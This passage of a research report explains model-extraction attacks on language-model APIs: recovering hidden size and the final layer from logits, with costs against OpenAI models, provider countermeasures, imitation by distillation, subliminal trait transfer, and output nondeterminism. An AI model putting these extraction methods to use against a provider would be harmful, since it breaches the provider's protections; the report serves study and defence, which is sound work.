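The list of logits is much longer than the hidden vector. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers, while the list has 32,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, with fixed weights, so the 32,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

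Suppose a toy model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. For a hidden vector (a, b), it computes these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | tea: a | coffee: b | milk: a + b | water: a − b | juice: 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two. If the five logits were unrelated, it would take five lists to produce all the others this way. Here it takes two, so the hidden size must be 2.

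Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore collect slightly more than h lists and calculate their singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. Ranked from largest to smallest, the values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop comes at almost exactly the 2,048th value.

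Providers usually return log probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax's probabilities, instead of logits. Within one list, the two differ by the same amount for every token, so the substitution hardly affects the method. It was harder to work with the interfaces of 2024 because they returned only a few log probabilities at a time, but Carlini and colleagues found ways to reconstruct complete lists.

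### Recovery up to a linear change

The logit lists also reveal the last layer itself, but not uniquely. In the toy example, the outsider can use the first two lists as the two columns of weights:

| Token | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| coffee | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| milk | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| water | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| juice | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |

With the recovered weights, prompt 3 has the hidden vector (2, 1) instead of (5, 5), but the logits are the same. The logit for "juice", for example, is 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10. The outsider cannot tell which version the model uses, because the model's earlier layers could have been built to produce (2, 1).

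In general, the recovered layer is W × G, where G is an unknown h × h grid of numbers. Carlini and colleagues prove that no queries to a standard transformer can determine W exactly. The ambiguity resembles the rescaling of ReLU units but involves many more numbers. For a hidden size of 1,024, G has about a million entries.

In principle, an attacker could remove part of this ambiguity. Transformers normally rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetectable and about half as many numbers unknown. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to use this to narrow the ambiguity. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), doing so is practically infeasible for large models with current methods. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports that the number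 of queries needed grows as the cube of the hidden size. For a hidden size of 4,096, the cube is about 69 billion.

### Tests on open models and on OpenAI's

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, where they could check the answers:

| Model | True hidden size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
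| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

They also compared the recovered weights with the real ones, after choosing the G that gave the best match. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, while random weights gave an error of 0.02.

The method estimated 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small, 11 fewer than the model has. To find out why, the researchers examined its hidden vectors directly. Over 10,000 queries at the model's default precision, the vectors varied in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision they varied in all 768, but the variation in about a dozen was much weaker than in the rest. The method had therefore correctly measured the number of dimensions the model effectively used, which can be smaller than the number its designers gave it.

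The researchers then attacked five commercial models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five estimates of the hidden size were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
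| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage. This took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. For the other three models, they estimated the cost but did not carry out the attack, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted the data afterwards.

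Carlini and colleagues also used the logits to work out which form of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the average from the hidden vector and so removes one direction. By counting directions in a slightly different way, they could tell that ada and babbage use LayerNorm.

The last layer holds about 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, only 2% of the total, and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. It cannot answer a new prompt by itself, because the other layers must first compute the hidden vector it takes as input. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The result mattered because no one had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, and because the hidden size gives a rough indication of how large a model is.

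### The same discovery at another university

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness, which they described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th.

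Designers usually choose powers of two, so Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096. They suspected that faulty outputs had raised the count, since each corrupted list can add a direction. About 500 such lists would explain the gap between the count and 4,096. Open models with a hidden size of 4,096 mostly have about 7 billion parameters, but gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it uses only some of them for each token. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed either number, so 4,096 is much less certain than the sizes of ada and babbage.

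Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as useful to customers. Retraining a model's last layer changes the space its logits lie in, so the space identifies a particular version. In a test on Pythia-70M, a list of logits fitted the space of the version that produced it but not the spaces of the versions saved just before and after. If a provider's logits change while the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. A customer could also check whether a supposedly original product is someone else's open model, although a dishonest provider could avoid detection by retraining it slightly.

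### How the providers responded

The 2024 attack relied on two features of the interface. One reported log probabilities, and the other, logit bias, lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for instance to keep a word out of the answers. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive.

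A customer described OpenAI's change in a forum thread called *Logit_bias does not work now*. From 3 March 2024, logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose, but no longer affected the log probabilities it reported. In December 2026, a help page from OpenAI still offered logit bias, though only on some models. The particular queries used in 2024 are no longer available for major models, according to Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*

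These changes restrict what customers can see, but the logits still lie in a low-dimensional space. Carlini and colleagues found their attack about ten times cheaper when it could use both features together, so separating them raises the cost without making recovery impossible. Removing logit bias would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could reconstruct complete lists without logit bias, but noted that customers have legitimate uses for it.

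Interfaces also limit how many probabilities they return. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the usual maximum, out of a vocabulary that may have 100,000 tokens. The hidden tokens often have little of the total probability. If the top 20 tokens have a combined probability of 0.97, a customer who sees their exact probabilities is missing only how the remaining 0.03 is divided. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that the uncertainty about the next token's distribution is limited to this remainder. The limit therefore protects the last layer better than it protects the model's behaviour, which someone can copy without recovering any weights.

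Another option is to make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small by adding small random components to its last layer, so that its hidden size appeared to be 1,024. The added components were too weak to affect the model's predictions much.

### Hiding the hidden size with noise

Boyle and colleagues looked for noise that would hide the hidden size without spoiling the model's text. Several simple kinds failed:

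- Adding the same noise to every list hardly changes the number of independent directions.
- Fresh noise for each query averages out when an attacker repeats the query. In their tests, this protection weakened after about 40 repetitions.
- Multiplying each logit by a random factor between 1 and 11 badly damaged the text, yet the hidden size was still visible.
- Sorting the noise into the same order as the logits keeps the likeliest tokens on top. But the sorted noise alone revealed the hidden size of Mistral-7B, an open model, even without the logits.

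The last failure shows how much information the ranking of the tokens carries. The researchers had replaced every logit with a random number and kept only that ranking.

Boyle and colleagues' own method computes the noise from the hidden vector, using a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Repeating a prompt produces the same noise, so averaging repeated responses doesn't remove it, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the provider stretches the logits without changing their order, which makes the noise less likely to change the ranking. They report that one version of this method withstood all the attacks they considered and kept text quality high.

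That is encouraging, but two defences for small networks, output rounding and TraintoDefend, also worked until someone adapted an attack to them. Tests of defences on real services are scarce too. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, reports that researchers test defences on commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks there.

### Why the other layers are harder to reach

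As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported recovering any other layer of a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further, because the earlier layers are non-linear. They gave five reasons why the attacks on small ReLU networks do not scale to language models:

1. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make the tiny changes that the attacks depend on.
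2. They use activation functions other than the ReLU.
3. They contain attention, normalisation and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and the attacks could not handle these.
4. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network the attacks had recovered.
5. Their interfaces return numbers of limited precision.

Asselineau and colleagues extended the attacks to GELU and SiLU, so the choice of activation function is no longer much of an obstacle. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used the curvature of the same two functions to attack parts of small image-recognition transformers. They approximately recovered most of one block's first-layer weights, but not their scale, and trained the rest of a replacement block. With this replacement, the model labeled more than 92% of images the same way as before.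 Rounding the outputs or adding noise seemed to stop the attack only when the researchers took measurements over smaller distances.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered complete transformer blocks with up to eight attention heads, two normalisation steps and two residual connections. The largest block had 1,049,088 parameters and took 268,088 queries, or about one for every four parameters. So few were enough because each query returned 256 numbers, for a total of about 65 per parameter.

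The same experiments weaken the objection about precision. Zheng and colleagues also attacked blocks that calculated entirely with 16-bit numbers. The copies' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.11% in one 16-bit format and 0.82% in another. However, they saw each block's whole output, whereas a commercial interface shows at most a few log probabilities, computed after many more layers.

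Size remains a serious obstacle. LLaMA 65B has about 60,000 times as many parameters as the largest block in these experiments, and that block's weights were random rather than trained. Zheng and colleagues leave trained language models to future work. They also describe a method for transformers with several layers, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026. It has been tried only on small artificial models, using 128-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than any commercial service uses.

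None of this work overcomes the first obstacle, the restriction to tokens as input. Zheng and colleagues could submit any list of numbers in place of a token, and Hasan and Vassilev queried the inner block directly. Bhattamishra and colleagues' proof for a single attention head also allows arbitrary vectors, and they say that their analysis has no immediate implications for real systems.

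## Experiments that train an imitation on a model's answers

An attacker who cannot recover a model's weights can instead train an imitation on its recorded answers. The imitation can then answer questions that nobody sent to the original.

A copy's answers to inputs outside the record depend partly on its own design. Suppose the record lists an answer of 4 for an input of 2 and an answer of 16 for an input of 4. A codebook with only these two rows has no answer for 3. A copy that draws a straight line between the two points will answer 10, and one that squares its input will answer 9, though both fit the record exactly.

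Larger imitation models often fail to reproduce even the answers they were trained on. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied a classifier that compares pairs of sentences. Their copy gave the same label as the original on about 94% of a sample of its training queries and on 82% of separate test questions. Unlike a codebook, which gives exact answers for the entries it contains and none for others, an imitation model gives approximate answers to all queries.

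### Copies of classifiers

Some early copies were nearly perfect because the originals were tiny. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a neural network with 2,225 parameters and one hidden layer of 20 units. They knew its design and could see the probability it assigned to every label. With 1,112 queries, about one for every two parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test records and 94.32% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, five for every parameter, agreement rose to 99.96% and 99.99%. Attacks that used only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries.

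Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried the 2016 approach on much larger image classifiers, and the copies did no better than chance. They succeeded when they started from a network that could already recognise everyday photographs. They sent each original 60,000 photographs from a general collection and trained the network on the probabilities that came back. *Knockoff Nets* reports these results for randomly chosen photographs:

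| What the original classifies | Share of its categories in the query collection | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The copy of the bird classifier was trained without photographs of more than 90% of the species it learned to name. Presumably it learned them from the small probabilities that the original gave each species for pictures of other things. Orekondy and colleagues also made what they considered a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30.

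Krishna and colleagues found that an imitation could be trained using queries that made no sense. The models they copied were versions of BERT, a language model that Google had released for others to adapt. They queried each model with random words or with text from Wikipedia, and trained their own BERT on the answers. One of the random questions was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

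| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy from random words: accuracy (agreement) | Copy from Wikipedia text: accuracy (agreement) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive or negative? | 93.1% | 90.1% (92.8%) | 91.4% (94.9%) | $62 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8% | 76.3% (80.4%) | 77.8% (82.2%) | $388 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 90.6 | 79.1 (78.1) | 86.1 (86.6) | $115 |

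The last row shows F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap, from 0 to 100.

Hiding the probabilities barely affected these copies. On the second task, agreement fell only from 82.2% to 80.9% when the original returned only its top label. Returning only labels seriously hinders the recovery of weights but hinders imitation much less. The loss was greater in *Knockoff Nets*, where accuracy fell to between 76% and 84% of the original level for a classifier with 256 categories. This is unsurprising, since a label hides 255 other probabilities there and only two in the sentence task.

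Much of the copies' skill came from the knowledge of English that BERT had gained in its earlier training. On the passage task, a copy that started from BERT scored 86.1, only 4.5 points below the original, although its training questions were scrambled. Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that had no earlier training. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the original's answers to real questions, but 58.9 when the questions were scrambled.

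### Why training does not give an identical copy

A network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are random, so an attacker might hope to get an identical copy by repeating those random choices. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They controlled the choices with seeds, which are numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable.

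1. They trained an original with one known seed for the starting weights and another for the order of the examples.
2. They used the original to label a set of pictures.
3. They trained copies on those labels, using both of the original's seeds, one of them, or neither. They repeated each run ten times.
4. They measured agreement on ordinary test pictures, on pictures altered to mislead the original, and on random pixels.

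| Inputs | Neither seed shared | Same starting weights | Same order | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Misleading pictures | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Starting from the original's weights did not help unless the examples also came in the same order. Sharing both helped mainly on unusual inputs, and the models still disagreed on 6.3% of test pictures. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processors, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round the results differently. These small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

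If two copies learn from the same answers but label a picture differently, their labels for it came from chance in the training rather than from the answers. An attacker who trains only one copy cannot tell which of its labels came from chance.

The original was right about 90% of the time. If a copy was equally accurate, then 93.4% agreement means that it repeated between a third and two-thirds of the original's mistakes, which would make it a poor copy for reconnaissance.

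Other experiments have exceeded 93.4% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues reached 99.96% with a tiny network whose probabilities they could see in full. Jagielski and colleagues themselves reached 97.6% on photographs of house numbers, using 4,000 queries and a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. With only 250 queries, that method reached 96.4%, while ordinary training reached 79.5%. In general, agreement falls sharply on inputs unlike the training examples.

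Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof by Das and others of a theoretical limit on learning deep networks with random weights. Any method that learns only from averages over many examples, as standard training does, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Exact extraction avoids this limit because it compares individual outputs. Trained networks don't have random weights, though, so the proof is weak evidence of how hard a particular commercial model is to imitate.

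### How much agreement comes from copying

Two models can agree often because both are usually right. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Their closest copy, trained on the classifier's answers for 1.3 million public photographs, had a fidelity (agreement with the original) of 96.24%, measured on the five most likely labels. A network of the same design, trained on the photographs' public labels without any queries, had a fidelity of 95.11%. Using the original's answers therefore added only about one percentage point.

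The experiments of Krishna and colleagues allow a similar comparison for text. They trained five originals for the passage task on the same data with different seeds. On real test questions, the best copy in the table above was less like its original than these five models were like each other. The copy agreed with its original at 86.6, while pairs of the five models agreed at 90.4 on average. On scrambled Wikipedia questions, the kind the copy had learned from, it was only slightly closer to its original than the five models were to each other, with scores of 59.2 and 53.0.

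High agreement also does not show that a copy has the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial weight recovery with training on the original's labels. Their copies of two small artificial networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. The program that searched for the units' signs used the original's true weights. When the researchers ran it without them, it made more mistakes, but the final agreement was still high.

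Biswas and colleagues got agreement of only 56.4% and 58.3% between the imitation and the original for two networks that classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. This was better than they got with ordinary distillation, but their method also had access to the original's internal values, which an outside attacker would not see.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several groups fine-tuned open language models on its answers, meaning they trained the existing models further with those answers as examples. Some concluded that their copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT.

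Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

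On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations did not help. The crowd workers had mostly noticed style, which Gudibande and colleagues measured separately:

| Measure | Before imitation | After 150 million tokens | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
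| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, which gives a rough upper limit on how close a copy can get. By most of these measures, the copy came almost that close. However, when the researchers asked about two machine-learning methods, the copy gave the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but the content was completely inaccurate.

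Imitation worked much better when it targeted a narrow task. Before imitation, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the general conversations lowered the model's score to 15. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers of the same type as the test raised it to 27.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, which used roughly 1,000 times as much data as the imitation did. They argue that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has. Their results for larger models support this, since starting from a better model raised the scores far more than training on more conversations did.

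### Copying reasoning from DeepSeek-R1

A later experiment produced much more capable copies. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through problems in writing before it answers. DeepSeek copied its own model by training smaller models on its output.

DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The training set had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions beat OpenAI's o1-mini at programming and mathematics.

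DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, directly on a model with 32 billion parameters. The distilled models did better, so smaller models gained more from training on R1's written solutions than from the kind of reinforcement learning that had trained R1.

Three differences may explain why this worked when copying ChatGPT had largely failed. One is the content of the data. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were about reasoning, which the tests measured. Gudibande and colleagues had used general conversations, and their imitations also did better when the examples matched the test.

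The examples also included the steps behind the answers. If a model answers 17 × 24 with only "408", the copier gets something like one row of a codebook. If it writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, the copier also gets a method that works for other products, such as 18 × 23.

Finally, DeepSeek started from stronger models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion in the ChatGPT experiment, and the newer models' initial training was also better. By Gudibande and colleagues' explanation, the Qwen and Llama models may already have learned much of the necessary mathematics, and R1's examples taught them to use it at length.

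Gudibande and colleagues varied the type of data and the size of the starting model separately, and both mattered. They did not compare worked solutions with bare answers, so their results do not show how much the worked steps contribute. The two experiments' findings are compatible, because a copier can teach a capable model a method with several hundred thousand worked examples but cannot give a weak model a large store of facts with a modest number of conversations. The R1 results are benchmark scores, so they do not show how often a smaller model gives the same answer as R1 or repeats its mistakes.

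### Copying commercial embedding models

Some companies sell embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A search engine can find relevant documents by comparing the list for a question with the lists for the documents. The customer sees the whole list, which contains far more information than a single word from a language model.

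Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. OpenAI's model returns 3,072 numbers for each text and Cohere's returns 1,024. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on up to 8.7 million texts with their lists, and put the cost at under $300. They then scored how well each system ranked search results, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for the larger of their two copies:

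| Original | Test material | Original alone | Copy for questions, original for documents | Copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | similar to the training texts | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| Cohere | 17 other collections | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | similar to the training texts | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI | 17 other collections | 52.5 | 47.4 | 46.7 |

On familiar material, the copy of Cohere's model did as well as the original. On other collections, both copies scored about 11% lower than the original.

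The mixed systems come closest to testing how faithfully a copy reproduces the original. They search with the copy's list for the question and the original's lists for the documents, which works only if the two models arrange texts in nearly the same way. Cohere's model and its copy evidently do, while OpenAI's model matches its copy less closely. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model is itself based on BERT, which could explain the difference, although OpenAI's longer lists may also be harder to reproduce.

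### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Answers can also carry information that no reader would find in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the second model sometimes developed the same preference and gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

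Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It generally occurred only when the imitation and the model it copied had started from the same weights.

A toy example shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Its preference for cats is a, and it outputs the number a + b, which is 2. Someone strengthens the preference by changing a to 3, so the output becomes 4. A second model also starts with a = b = 1 and is trained to output 4. Training divides the change equally between the two weights, so both become 2. The second model's preference for cats has doubled, although its training data contained only numbers. In a model with a different starting point, the output might depend on b and another weight, c, and learning to output 4 would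 leave a unchanged.

Two people can therefore train on the same query record and get different things from it, whereas a codebook's rows mean the same to everyone who holds them. A copier whose model is unrelated to the original gets mainly what the answers express, such as facts, methods and style. A copier who starts from the same weights as the original did may also get traits that the answers do not express, and removing every mention of a trait from the data would not reliably prevent this.

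The shared starting point may not fully explain the effect. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The results with OpenAI's models are hard to interpret on this point because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Ordinary copying also seems to work better when the copy and the original start from the same model. In one comparison, Krishna and colleagues started the copies from the smaller version of BERT. The copy judged whether one sentence follows from another with 75.7% accuracy when the original had also started from that version, and 72.5% when the original had started from the larger one. Nobody has shown that this benefit has the same cause as subliminal learning. Starting the copy from a stronger model also helped.

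### Comparing the experiments

These experiments measure different things under different conditions, so ranking them by their percentages would be misleading. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers design and evaluate such attacks. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Even within those 47, they could compare only a small fraction of the attacks with each other.

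The attackers in those papers differ in what they know about the training data and the original model's design, in what the model returns to them, and in how many queries they can make. Few of the papers state these assumptions, so the reviewers usually had to infer them from the experiments. The reviewers considered the research outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about evaluation methods.

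Oliynyk and colleagues list accuracy, fidelity and transferability as three common measures of success. Transferability is how often an input altered to fool the copy also fools the original. Many papers report too few of the relevant measures. *Knockoff Nets*, for example, gives the accuracy of its copies but not their fidelity.

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as a second answer from a chatbot or, for a classifier, a model trained independently for the same task. Experiments also need to repeat the training to show how much of the result is due to chance. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) generates thousands of variants of a copy by randomly switching off some of its units. But it trains only one original model for each dataset and extracts it once with each attack, so the variants cannot show how much a second copy, trained from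 scratch, would differ.

A copy that agrees with the original on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs may still differ from it on others. A standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the two disagree on no more than about 3 inputs in 10,000. For a service that answers a million queries a day, that could mean up to about 300 answers a day that differ from the original's. The rule applies only to inputs of the kind tested, and the copies by Jagielski and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues did much worse on other kinds.

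## Tests of whether a language model behaves like a fixed table

A codebook is reliable only if the same input always gives the same output and the system behind it stays the same. An attacker with an incomplete codebook also needs to be able to predict the missing rows from the known ones. A block cipher under one key meets the first two conditions, but its designers make sure that known rows don't help predict unknown ones. Language models give varying answers to the same question, and providers alter the models, but the answer to one question is often a good guide to the answer to another.

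### Different answers to the same prompt

At any temperature above zero, the program that runs a language model draws each token at random. In the four-word example from the start of the report, the words that could follow "So long and thanks for" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1. Two runs pick the same word with probability

0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² = 0.33

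If all 20 words of an answer were this uncertain, two runs would match about once in 4 billion attempts. At a temperature of 0.1, they would match about once in seven attempts. Real answers repeat more often than this because many tokens are almost certain, such as one that completes a word.

An attacker who wants a fixed table would therefore set the temperature to zero, but some services don't allow this. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models reject any request that sets a temperature, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. A model can also behave almost like a fixed table when the temperature is above zero. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a cloud service on which Gemini 3 Pro took the same steps in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. Its answers began to vary properly only when the researchers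 changed a second setting.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. An attacker who had recorded one answer would have matched at most 7.8% of the 1,000.

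All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After a split like this, the model is continuing two different texts, so the answers can diverge further.

The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,230 one at a time, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230 both times and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds this to 1,240.

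Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers. Many engineers attribute variation in a model's answers to the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which may finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time. This happens in some of the steps used for training, but the lab notes that the usual programs for answering prompts avoid such steps.

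A server processes prompts from several customers together in a batch, and the set of requests in each batch varies. The server's programs divide up the additions differently for small and large batches, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is. No codebook could include the service's load as part of the input, because customers cannot see it.

When Thinking Machines Lab switched to programs that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These programs are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

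*GYROval* (2026) reports that customers of commercial services have no guarantee that a model will behave like a fixed table, quoting a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature zero.

### How large the numerical differences are

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much language models' token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, repeating each prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts. For about 90% of the probabilities, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the gap reached 5 percentage points.

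The large gaps occurred where two or more leading tokens had similar probabilities. Under the softmax formula, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding adds 0.05 to the logit, a probability of 0.5 rises by about 1.2 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 rises by only 0.05 points. "Queens" and "New York City" presumably had similar probabilities, so a tiny change could reverse their order.

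Fu and colleagues found much the same pattern on every chip and in every model they tested, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 with as few as 270 million parameters. The variation grew with the batch size. All the models fit on one chip, and they expect that spreading a model over several chips would add more variation.

Different wording doesn't always mean different behaviour. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested models as agents, which answer a question by taking a series of actions. Each model attempted 20 questions five times:

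| Model | Different action sequences in five runs, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |

At temperature zero, two of the models took the same actions every time, while Llama averaged more than two different sequences of actions per question. Accuracy hardly changed with temperature. Most of this variation is harmless to someone who wants a model that can do the task, but it matters more to someone who wants to reproduce individual answers, including mistakes.

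### How many repeats an attacker needs

If a model's answers vary, the thing to record is how often it gives each one. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question with an unknown probability p. An attacker asks n times and uses the share of "yes" answers as an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by t or more:

Pr[ |estimate − p| ≥ t ] ≤ 2e<sup>−2nt²</sup>

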